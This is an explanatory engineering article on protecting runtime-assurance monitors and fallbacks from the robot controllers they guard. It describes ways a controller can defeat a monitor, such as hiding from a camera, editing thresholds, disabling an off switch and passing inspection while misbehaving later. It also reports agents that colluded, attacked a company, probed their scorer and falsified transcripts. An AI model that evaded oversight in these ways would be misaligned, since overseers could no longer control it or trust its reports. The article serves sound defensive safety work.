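# Protecting the runtime monitor and fallback from tampering by the system they control

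## Runtime assurance and the six conditions its guarantee rests on

Runtime assurance is a method for operating a machine under a controller that nobody has proved safe. When an accident is near, a monitor hands the machine over to a much simpler controller. The unproven controller can be a neural network, a large conventional program or a human being. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, opens with a case in which it was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the terrain.

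Runtime assurance appeals to engineers of robots with learned controllers mostly because it reduces verification work. They verify only the small, simple part of the system, not the neural network. Their proof does not get harder as the network grows, and they need not redo it after retraining.

The guarantee assumes that the learned controller, and the computer it runs on, cannot interfere with the monitor. An unconscious pilot cannot interfere with Auto GCAS, but a conscious one can, since the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for the system include letting the pilot interrupt a recovery and turn the system off. Those privileges are sensible for a trained officer, but giving them to an unverified neural network would remove the guarantee. Protecting the monitor and the standby controller from the system they control is therefore a separate problem, and the first step is to identify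 exactly what the guarantee requires.

### One cycle through the Simplex architecture

The most common form of runtime assurance is a design called Simplex. It has five parts. The plant is the physical robot: body, motors, brakes. The learned controller normally drives it. The monitor judges whether the learned controller may stay in charge, the fallback is the simple controller that takes over if not, and the switch is the point where one or the other's command goes through to the motors. (The literature has many names for these. A "baseline", "safety", "backup" or "reversionary" controller is a fallback.)

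A control cycle begins with the sensors, which measure the state of the plant, such as its position and speed. The learned controller uses those measurements to compute a command for the motors. The fallback also computes a command, which is not used on most cycles. The monitor then works out which states the plant could reach if the learned controller keeps control until the next cycle. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) divides this check into two parts: every state the plant could pass through during the period must be safe, and every state it could be in at the end must be one from which the fallback can still keep it safe. If both hold, the switch passes the learned controller's command to the motors; otherwise it passes the fallback's. The cycle repeats many times a second.

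Runtime assurance also needs a rule for when the fallback hands control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) put Simplex on a parcel-delivery robot and made the fallback keep control for a minimum "dwell time", because switching too quickly between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. In other designs, the fallback keeps control until a human operator resets the system.

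### Safe states, recoverable states and a robot near a wall

A state is safe if no harm has happened in it. That is a weak property. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not hit anything yet. What matters for the monitor is whether the fallback can still prevent the crash. If C is the set of safe states, and φ(t; x) is the state the plant reaches from x after the fallback has run for time t, then the recoverable set is

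R = { x : φ(t; x) is in C for every t ≥ 0 }.

Hobbs and colleagues call C the "constraint set" and R a "safe set", but "recoverable" is a less confusing term for R. R is defined for a particular fallback on a particular plant, so weaker brakes mean a smaller R. A monitor can check the condition for "every t ≥ 0" by simulating the fallback for only a few seconds, provided the simulated path stays in C and ends in a state where the robot can remain, such as at rest.

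Take a wheeled robot driving straight at a wall. The gearing of its motors limits it to 2 m/s (a limit inside the learned controller's own software would be worth nothing here), and its brakes slow it at 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, so from top speed

2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m.

At 0.4 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the robot is still in a safe state, but it will hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s however hard it brakes. If the monitor waited for the boundary of the safe states, it would act too late to prevent the collision. It has to act at the boundary of the recoverable set, and in practice somewhat earlier, because no system reacts instantly.

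If the monitor takes a reading every 0.05 s, and sensor lag, computation and the brakes add another 0.05 s, the reaction delay is 0.1 s, in which the robot covers 0.2 m. The monitor must therefore switch at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m. In the worst case, a reading just above 0.7 m leaves the learned controller in charge. The next reading, at 0.6 m, triggers the switch, the brakes engage at 0.5 m, and the robot stops just short of the wall.

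That number includes no buffer, and a real design would add one. But designers are under pressure to keep buffers small, because a monitor that intervenes too early is a nuisance and people turn it off. For Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots fly at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, then used those flights to set the criterion that an automatic recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Small buffers are good engineering when the only threat is chance, but they also mean that even a small influence on the monitor can matter.

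### What the proof covers

The safety argument has the shape of an induction: the robot starts out recoverable, each cycle either keeps it recoverable or hands it over in time, and from a recoverable state the fallback keeps it safe. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, worked this out in a theorem prover at NASA, with a vehicle braking before a wall as their test case. They reduce the safety of the whole system to three things to prove:

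- At the start the vehicle is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the unverified controller in charge holds or the vehicle already satisfies a "handover" condition.
- Every run of the unverified controller under the monitor stays safe, and if the monitor's condition has failed by the end of it, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs.

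Slagel and colleagues' monitor samples at intervals, as real monitors do, and they report that they discovered how long the interval could be by trying to prove the theorem. The margin has to include the drift between samples, like the 0.2 m above.

This proof treats the unverified controller as a black box and assumes only a limit on acceleration. The theorem covers any controller, even a hostile one, as long as it can only set the vehicle's acceleration. A program on a real computer can do more than issue commands, but the model gives the controller no way to rewrite the monitor's condition, lengthen the sampling interval, reach the brakes by another route or change the measured position. Hobbs and colleagues similarly claim that an assured system is safe whichever primary controller one chooses, and there too the controllers differ only in the command signals they send.

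Whatever the mathematics gives away for free, the engineering has to supply. For a robot under Simplex it comes to six conditions:

1. Nothing has altered the code or data of the monitor and the fallback.
2. The monitor and the fallback both run on time.
3. Every command to the motors passes through the switch.
4. The monitor can tell from its sensors when to switch.
5. The fallback can still recover the robot.
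6. A safe state exists, and the robot can reach it once the learned controller loses control.

### Breaking them one at a time

Any of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold, and the example of the robot approaching a wall shows the result. If the brakes engage at a distance d from the wall that is too short for the robot to stop, it hits the wall at √(v² − 2ad), where v is its speed when braking starts and a is its deceleration. The figures below use the worst-case timing.

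**Altered data (condition 1).** Suppose something changes the braking rate stored in the monitor's memory from 4 to 8 m/s². The monitor now computes a stopping distance of 0.25 m, adds the usual 0.2 m and switches to the fallback 0.45 m from the wall. The brakes take effect at 0.25 m, and the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s, even though the monitor's program is unchanged. Early Simplex designs made this kind of change easier than necessary. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) points out that they ran the monitor, fallback and complex controller as ordinary application programs, so the operating system and the middleware (the layer that carries messages between programs) also had to behave correctly.

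**Lateness (condition 2).** If the reaction takes 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s and the other numbers stay the same, the robot covers 0.4 m before the brakes engage, has 0.3 m left and hits at about 1.3 m/s. At 0.35 s, it hits before braking begins. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), by the inventors of Simplex, anticipates this problem. It notes that a faulty application can use more processor time than expected, and proposes either counting the cycles the application uses or giving the safety controller a higher priority.

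**A second path (condition 3).** In this case the monitor is correct and prompt, but the motor drive also takes commands through a maintenance port that the learned controller's computer can reach. The switch selects the fallback's braking command, but a "full speed" command arrives through the port and the drive obeys it. The robot hits the wall at 2 m/s, 0.35 s after crossing the 0.7 m line. In the 1995 design, the safety controller handles all communication between the application it guards and the rest of the system, "perhaps including device I/O", meaning the signals to and from the hardware. For a robot, the safety controller must handle device I/O, because the signals to the hardware cause the damage.

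**A wrong reading (condition 4).** If the range sensor reads 0.3 m too long, the display shows 0.7 m when the wall is 0.4 m away. The brakes then engage 0.2 m from the wall, and the impact comes at about 1.5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common software checks on inputs, one for a missing "heartbeat" signal from a component and one for values outside a reasonable range. Neither would catch this error, because the reading arrived on schedule and 0.7 m is an ordinary value. A bad reading can also make the fallback dangerous. The engineers of Auto GCAS had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not make the system roll an aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground.

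**A fallback that no longer suffices (condition 5).** On a wet floor the brakes might manage only 2 m/s². Stopping then takes a full metre, but the robot has only half a metre, so it collides at 1.4 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals with software failures but may not work once a physical failure has changed how the plant responds. Even if nothing breaks, a learned controller can use up what the fallback depends on just by driving. For this reason, Phan and colleagues treat battery charge as part of safety. Their rover turns back to the last power station it visited when its charge falls below a threshold, which they derive from a guarantee that the way back uses no more energy than the way out did.

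**No safe state to reach (condition 6).** So far, stopping has counted as safe, which is reasonable for a four-wheeled robot on a level floor. But a robot balancing on two wheels needs constant small motor corrections to stay upright even after it brakes, and if the power is cut, it falls on anyone next to it. Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional because of this difference. A plant needs one only if it can do damage when something in it fails, that is, if it is not "fail-safe". For machines that cannot simply stop, Hobbs and colleagues list alternatives: a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours.

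### How much a verified fallback buys

A robot maker who advertises a "formally verified safety controller" has usually verified a control law. In the example, that would be a proof that braking at 4 m/s² from 2 m/s stops the robot within 0.5 m. The whole scheme needs this proof, but it covers only part of condition 5. It assumes that the robot is still recoverable and that the brakes still deliver 4 m/s², and it doesn't show that either is true at a given moment during operation. Jäger and colleagues state similar limits for their fallback. Its guarantee holds only within a "region of attraction", the set of states from which it provably stabilises the robot, and only under the assumptions of the analysis. The monitor therefore has to account for both limits and switch to the fallback before the learned controller drives the robot outside them.

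The proof does not cover the other five conditions. In the maintenance port case, the verified law computed the right command, but the command had no effect. One variant, Black-Box Simplex, does not need a verified fallback, because its monitor checks each recovery plan before relying on it. The monitor must then be proved correct instead, and it is still just as exposed to tampering.

### Where Simplex came from

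Simplex was developed for factories that were afraid to change working software, not to defend against attackers. The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute describes a research department that had improved a product's yield on a pilot plant but never got the change into production, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the line and cost thousands of dollars. The usual protection was to have several identical computers vote on each output, but this did not help with upgrades. If the new version ran on a minority of the machines, the others would outvote it, and if it ran on a majority, a bug could shut down the plant. Simplex let the new version control the plant while an older, dependable controller stood by. In a demonstration, an inverted pendulum stayed up while audience members rewrote its control software and added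 whatever bugs they liked.

The group's later papers have the same concern. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process so that engineers can introduce new control software while the system runs. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) is concerned with bugs in bought-in components. Several of the six conditions are fairly easy to meet against faults like these, because a bug that makes a controller steer badly is not especially likely to also change the monitor's threshold in memory.

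The 1995 report considers malice once. A version with three computers, in which any two can vote out the one in charge, was supposed to survive "malicious attempts", even by someone with full administrative rights on one machine. But the theorem assumes that the attempts are confined to that machine, which is a demanding premise because it includes most of conditions 1 to 3.

Defence against an adversary became the main purpose only later, after the Stuxnet worm had reprogrammed industrial controllers to run motors outside their safe speeds while operators saw normal readings. Mohan and colleagues wrote in 2012 that earlier work had used Simplex mainly to help with verification, and that they were using it to defend against malware in the complex controller. They put the monitor and the fallback on a separate chip from the processor that ran the complex controller. Their stated assumptions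 include that this chip is trusted and that only authorised engineers can access it.

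## How a controlled system could affect its monitor, and why it might

Whether a learned controller can break one of the six conditions depends on what it can reach, such as motors, memory, a network or the people nearby. Engineers can work out most of this from a wiring diagram and a list of permissions. Researchers know much less about whether it will do so, which depends on how its makers trained it. "Motive" here means only the cause of an interference, and doesn't imply that a controller has wishes.

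### What three kinds of controller can reach

The simplest kind of controlled system is a network with fixed weights that turns sensor readings into motor commands, a few numbers per cycle, and outputs nothing else. It cannot rewrite the monitor's memory or send a message to a maintenance port, so it cannot directly affect conditions 1 and 3, provided the program that receives its numbers can handle unexpected values. But by moving the robot, it can hold an arm in front of a camera (condition 4), drain the battery or overheat the brakes (condition 5), or drive onto a ramp where stopping is unsafe (condition 6). If the network shares a processor with the monitor, its calculations can make the monitor late (condition 2). It can also affect condition 1 indirectly, because a robot that stops every few minutes gives its operators a reason to loosen the monitor's threshold.

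A policy that is still learning on the robot has the same outputs as a fixed policy, but it also runs a learning program. That program writes to memory and needs far more computation, so it has more ways to delay the monitor or, on a computer without memory protection, to corrupt it. A learning policy that earns more reward when a camera is blocked will also block it more and more often, whereas a fixed policy that blocks the camera by accident will keep doing so at about the same rate. Similarly, if operators tend to let the robot proceed after a certain movement, the policy can learn to make that movement.

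The third kind is a language-model agent that can run code and use a network. In a warehouse, it might plan a robot's errands and leave the steering to a separate motor network. If its permissions are loose, it can affect all six conditions, mostly through software. It could change the braking rate in the monitor's configuration file (1), start jobs that fill the processor (2), send commands straight to a motor drive (3), alter a camera's calibration (4), cancel a charging trip (5) or pick a destination where the robot cannot safely stop (6). It can also write to people, and a technician may agree if it politely asks for a temporary override.

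### Faults, side effects and plans

A fault is interference that has no purpose. For example, a memory leak in the controller's software can use up the memory the monitor needs, as it would for any other program. Engineers can estimate how often such faults happen, and if one hits the monitor at the exact moment the robot nears a wall, the timing is a coincidence.

Interference that arises as a side effect of optimisation is less random than accidental interference. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that does so by weakening the monitor, so the interference concentrates where the monitor is weak. Interference can also be deliberate, in which case the system represents the monitor in some form and chooses actions because they would defeat it. Such a system can exploit a weakness the first time it comes up, without leaving a history of trial and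 error in the logs that people could have noticed beforehand.

### A pose that pays for itself

Take a robot arm whose monitor watches the workspace through a camera and takes over when a hand comes too near. Each takeover costs the learned controller 10 units of reward. In the usual pose, takeovers happen in 20% of cycles, for an expected cost of 0.20 × 10 = 2 units a cycle. In another pose, the elbow hides part of the workspace from the camera, takeovers fall to 5% of cycles, and the cost falls to 0.5. The pose saves 1.5 units a cycle. If it loses less than that in slower or clumsier work, training will favour it. In general, a pose with takeover rate p₁ beats one with rate p₀ when

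(p₀ − p₁) × K > c,

where K is the cost of a takeover and c is what the pose costs in lost work. Nothing in this comparison refers to a monitor.

The formula also doesn't distinguish hiding from caution. Suppose the arm could reach the same 5% takeover rate by slowing down near hands, losing 1.2 units a cycle, while hiding loses only 0.3. Both score higher than the usual pose, but hiding scores 0.9 higher than slowing down. Takeovers in the logs would fall by three quarters whether the arm was hiding or had become safer. If the arm is hiding and hands come as close as before, the monitor should still act in 20% of cycles but acts in only 5%, so it misses 75% of the takeovers it should make.

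Removing the penalty for a fallback takeover may not remove the incentive to avoid one. If the arm earns 1 unit of reward per cycle of work and the fallback keeps control for ten cycles, the arm still loses about 10 units.

The example assumes that takeovers occur during training, that they lower the reward, that the system tries the pose often enough in training to measure its effect, and that the algorithm credits the pose with avoiding the later loss of reward. The last assumption is false for some common algorithms.

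### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, interruptions can change the task a system learns to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner still wants the boxes fetched.

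Their formal setting looks a lot like Simplex. A function I gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption, an interruption policy π_INT takes over, and π is the learner's own policy. The robot then follows

θ I π_INT + (1 − θ I) π,

where θ is a cap on how reliably interruptions take effect. Orseau and Armstrong call π safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it comes to act as well as a policy that is optimal on the assumption that no interruption will ever happen again.

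They test two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table Q(s, a) with the estimated value of each action a in each state s, and after every step they move one entry towards a target. If r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount on later rewards, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), for the action a′ that the robot executes next.

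When an interruption forces a poor next action a′, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the action that led there. Q-learning updates as if the best action will follow, so the interruption doesn't affect its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws a′ from the learner's own policy instead of using the executed action.

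The counterexample for Sarsa shows how a learner can learn to avoid interruptions. It can stay in one state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or visit a second state for a reward of 1 per step. Interruptions happen only in the second state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, visiting would be worth 2 without interruptions, but it is worth at most 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. Staying away is worth 1.8, so the learner gives up a tenth of its reward on every step and is never interrupted again.

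The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa rest on assumptions that a robot with a runtime monitor may not meet. They assume a finite world in which every state can be reached from every other, which rules out permanent damage such as a broken arm. They also require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including the states where the monitor steps in, so some interruptions have to fail. One of the paper's schedules sets θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to 1 − c/log t at step t, with c at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps. A smaller c lowers the figure, but not to zero. Such failures are tolerable in a simulator, but on a real robot, a monitor that skips takeovers so that the controller can learn provides no guarantee.

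### What the algorithm counts as its own action

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of filling in a table, could be made safely interruptible. Many controllers for walking robots come from these methods. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) answers part of the question. Langlois and Everitt start from the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount), and add a function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The Simplex switch is one such function. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who simulates the network before letting it act.

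A learner can lose less reward to overrides in two ways. It can move towards states where overrides are weaker, as in the hiding pose, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It can also learn a policy that does not trigger the override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive.

They built a small test with both options, in which the learner chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. In simulation, doing the task as intended gives a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1. For real, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before any real run, a supervisor simulates the policy. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run, which gives a reward of −3. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. They also ran the algorithms on a grid-world in which a supervisor may stop the agent unless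 the agent first disables its off switch.

| Algorithm | Choice in the supervision test | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task; exploits in both settings, and the supervisor aborts the run | No |
| Virtual Sarsa (updates from its own policy's next action) | Same as Q-learning | No |
| Empirical Sarsa (updates from the executed next action) | Simulated task, where nobody checks; exploits | Yes |
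| Evolution strategies (a policy-search method) | Real task; exploits there but works honestly in simulation | Yes |

In the last row, an evolution strategy produced a policy that behaves well under inspection and badly afterwards. An evolution strategy tries out many policies and moves towards those with more total reward. It contains no planner and no model of a supervisor, so a system can behave this way without having a plan.

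For the robot arm, these results imply that empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies would learn the hiding pose if it reduces reward by less than 1.5 units. Q-learning would not, provided the software logs the action the arm executed. If the software instead logs the action the controller proposed, Q-learning treats the takeover as part of the environment and learns to avoid it like any other obstacle. Langlois and Everitt note this effect of the choice of logged action, which means a single line of logging code can create or remove the incentive to avoid the takeover.

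An algorithm that ignores overrides has other weaknesses. In another grid-world, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes later actions erratic. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, unlike the two that disabled the switch. Similarly, a robot that ignores takeovers can keep approaching the same wall, so the monitor has to stop it each time. If the designer wants the robot to learn from takeovers, they have to affect its training, which brings back the incentive to prevent them.

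These are toy worlds, and the convergence proofs cover small tables, not large neural networks. Langlois and Everitt briefly mention a more realistic case, in which William Saunders and colleagues trained a filter to block dangerous actions and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled it. A learned monitor is probably easier to fool this way than the simple distance check in the wall example.

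### When a robot would leave its off switch alone

Everything so far could happen without the controller representing its overseer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that does represent one. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The incentive to wait is

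Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U.

For example, suppose the robot gives 80% probability to U = 10 and 20% to U = −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly has an expected value of 8, because the human blocks the bad case. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in both cases, the expected value of waiting is 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is below 4 when e is greater than one third. A robot that is certain the action is worth 4 expects only 4(1 − e) from waiting, so it will bypass the human if there is any chance of error.

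Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. A certain robot waits only for a perfectly rational human. For a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ², they find

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ measures how strongly the human's permission tracks the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More doubt in the robot and better judgement in the human both favour waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the shape of the belief and the pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

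This is a good argument for building doubt into a robot, but a weak one for trusting a robot with access to its own monitor. Its premises are that the robot's goal is the human's benefit, that the human knows more about U than the robot does, and that the human's decision is the only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that without the last premise, a robot might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. A runtime monitor also differs from the "rational human" in the argument. It has no information about the value of the task, and it is designed to switch early to leave a buffer, so many takeovers would look like errors to a controller that is confident in its task.

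In the paper's simulations, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows as the robot gets more actions to choose from. A manufacturer would therefore be under pressure to reduce the robot's uncertainty.

### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem, in which an agent tampers with the process that computes its reward. They write the reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function's setting as implemented on the computer. The agent may be able to influence this setting so that it differs from the one the designers intended. Reward-function tampering changes Θ or the feedback that trains it, while input tampering changes the information about S that the function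 receives. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own. A monitor that accepts updates over the same link would have the same weakness.

Everitt and colleagues define motive narrowly enough to check. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. They draw each decision problem as a diagram of causes, with arrows from actions through states to rewards. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from an action to a reward, though such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists. They also describe design principles that remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, and they argue that these principles hold however capable the agent becomes. They analyse agents that learn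 while deployed, and leave training on previously collected data for later work.

For the arm, the path runs from action to pose to camera image to takeover to reward. Engineers can cut some paths of this kind completely. For example, if no command from the controlled system can change the monitor's memory, the system can have no incentive to change it. Engineers can't completely cut the path through the camera, because the monitor has to respond to where the robot is, and the controller moves the robot. Isolating the computer can therefore protect conditions 1 to 3 much more fully than conditions 4 to 6.

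### The Hugging Face incident

The best recent evidence on motive comes from software agents rather than robots. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of language-model agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

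The agents were mostly interested in the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer's code, information about it or access to it. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures come from classifications by AI agents, which METR did not have time to check carefully.

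An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken through the specified weakness, so many agents had no legitimate way to pass. They soon found a way to produce the right answer without solving the task, but they concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but the agents tried to get around it anyway. At least 20% of those in the dataset expressed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts, some recorded actions differed from what the agent had run. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and it did not find that the agents achieved a general way around the scorer during the period it studied.

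This looks more like a deliberate plan than anything in the grid-worlds does. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the scorer, compared ways to mislead it and often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. Maximising their own scores does not explain everything they did, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so its report cannot show how much of the planning began as a side effect of optimisation.

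The agents in this incident communicated through a shared store of software packages that had not been designed to carry messages or to keep its users apart. Similarly, a robot's monitor and controller may share a log folder or an update server that isn't on any safety diagram, and the controller could reach the monitor through it.

The Hugging Face attack is only a partial guide to how other systems might behave. The agents could run code, their task was hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such requests. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on another OpenAI model, which METR also used for much of its analysis, and METR says it cannot rule out that this model misled it. Researchers have separately reported that some language models resisted shutdown in tests, but nobody staged the Hugging Face attack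 as a test of disobedience.

### How far a sceptic is right

Most deployed robot policies have far less access than this. They are fixed networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands, with no file system or network connection to misuse. Everitt and colleagues wrote in the 2021 version of their paper that reinforcement-learning agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Language-model agents have since made that remark outdated, but it still seems right for a network that only steers a vacuum cleaner. None of the experiments above used a physical robot. And if the makers trained the policy in a simulator without the monitor, takeovers never affected its reward, so the first premise of the pose example is false. For such a robot, a sensible engineer would spend most of the budget for conditions 1 to 3 on protecting against ordinary faults.

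The sceptic's case is weaker when data from the field is used for retraining. Suppose a company tries to make its arm safer by retraining it, without a reward function, to imitate recorded episodes in which no takeover occurred. The network stays fixed while the robot is running. Suppose also that each episode lasts ten independent cycles, with the same takeover rates as before, 20% per cycle in the usual pose and 5% in the hiding pose. An episode in the usual pose then passes the filter with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and one in the hiding pose with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the arm used the hiding pose in 5% of the original episodes, those episodes make up about 23% of the filtered data. If the retrained arm copies these proportions, a second round of filtering raises the share to about 62%.

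The controlled system's reach can also change while the motor policy stays the same. Suppose the manufacturer adds a language-model agent to take spoken orders and gives it an account on the robot's main computer. The controlled system can then run code, so an argument that assumes it is a network that only outputs motor commands no longer applies.

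## The trusted computing base: what has to work for the guarantee to hold

A monitor is a program, so it works only if the computer running it works. A robot's trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and firmware (software built into a device) whose failure could break the safety guarantee. The robot will still stop in front of a wall if a part outside the base crashes, misbehaves or is taken over by an attacker. But a failure inside the base could let it hit the wall even if the monitor's code has been proved correct. Designers therefore try to keep the base small, and they start by identifying what is in it.

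### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs, because locks and guarded phone lines don't stop someone who is already on the machine. An unverified controller on a robot's own computer is in much the same position as that user.

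Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, another program or a device, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

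- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a program can rewrite is no check.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to use a device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism does not meet the requirements either. Its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions are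 too many to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since test teams had broken into it several times.

Anderson put little weight on break-in tests as evidence of security, because they can reveal flaws but leave the system's security unknown when the team fails to get in.

For a robot, "tamper-proof" corresponds to condition 1 (nothing has altered the monitor and fallback) and "always invoked" to condition 3 (every command passes through the switch). Engineers keep the mechanism small so that they can check whether those conditions hold. The other conditions need separate treatment because controlling a robot differs from controlling access to a file. A program can wait for permission to read a file, so a slow reference monitor is only annoying, but a slow runtime monitor lets the robot hit the wall. A reference monitor also uses a table inside the computer, whereas a runtime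 monitor depends on measurements of the physical world.

Anderson assumed that the hardware works, and noted that hardware faults had rarely mattered for security. A robot maker can't make the same assumption, because a hardware fault can disable the brakes even if it leaks no secrets.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, a part of a system is "trusted" if the guarantee relies on it, whether or not anyone has examined it. It is "trustworthy" if there is good evidence that it does what the guarantee needs. An engineer who runs a monitor on ordinary Linux trusts the kernel's tens of millions of lines of code, and has probably read almost none of them.

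Engineers can collect evidence about the parts they trust, such as the machine-checked proof for the small kernel seL4, or they can arrange the system so that they trust fewer parts. For most components, the only evidence is years of use without a known failure. That record is decent evidence about accidental faults, but weak evidence that the component will withstand a controller that training has rewarded for avoiding takeovers, because such a controller may put the component into situations that ordinary use never produced.

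### The base for a braking robot

The robot in the earlier example drives at 2 m/s, has to switch to its fallback 0.7 m from the wall and has to be braking by 0.5 m. Suppose its learned controller, monitor, switch and fallback all run on one computer under one operating system. The trusted computing base consists of every part whose failure could make the robot hit the wall.

| Part | A failure that defeats the stop |
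|---|---|
| Code of the monitor, switch and fallback | A reversed comparison leaves the learned controller in charge near the wall |
| Operating system | The scheduler, which shares out processor time, runs the monitor too late |
| Drivers (programs that operate devices) | The range sensor's driver keeps returning an old reading |
| Processor and memory | A flipped bit changes the stored threshold |
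| Boot and update path | The computer loads an outdated or altered monitor when it starts |
| Configuration files | A wrong braking rate makes the threshold too short |
| Clock | The timer that wakes the monitor runs slow |
| Power | The monitor's supply fails while the motors keep running |

The timing entries are less forgiving than they look. The example has no spare time, so an extra delay of δ seconds costs the robot 2δ metres of braking distance. Its speed at the wall is then

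√(2² − 2 × 4 × (0.5 − 2δ)) = 4√δ m/s,

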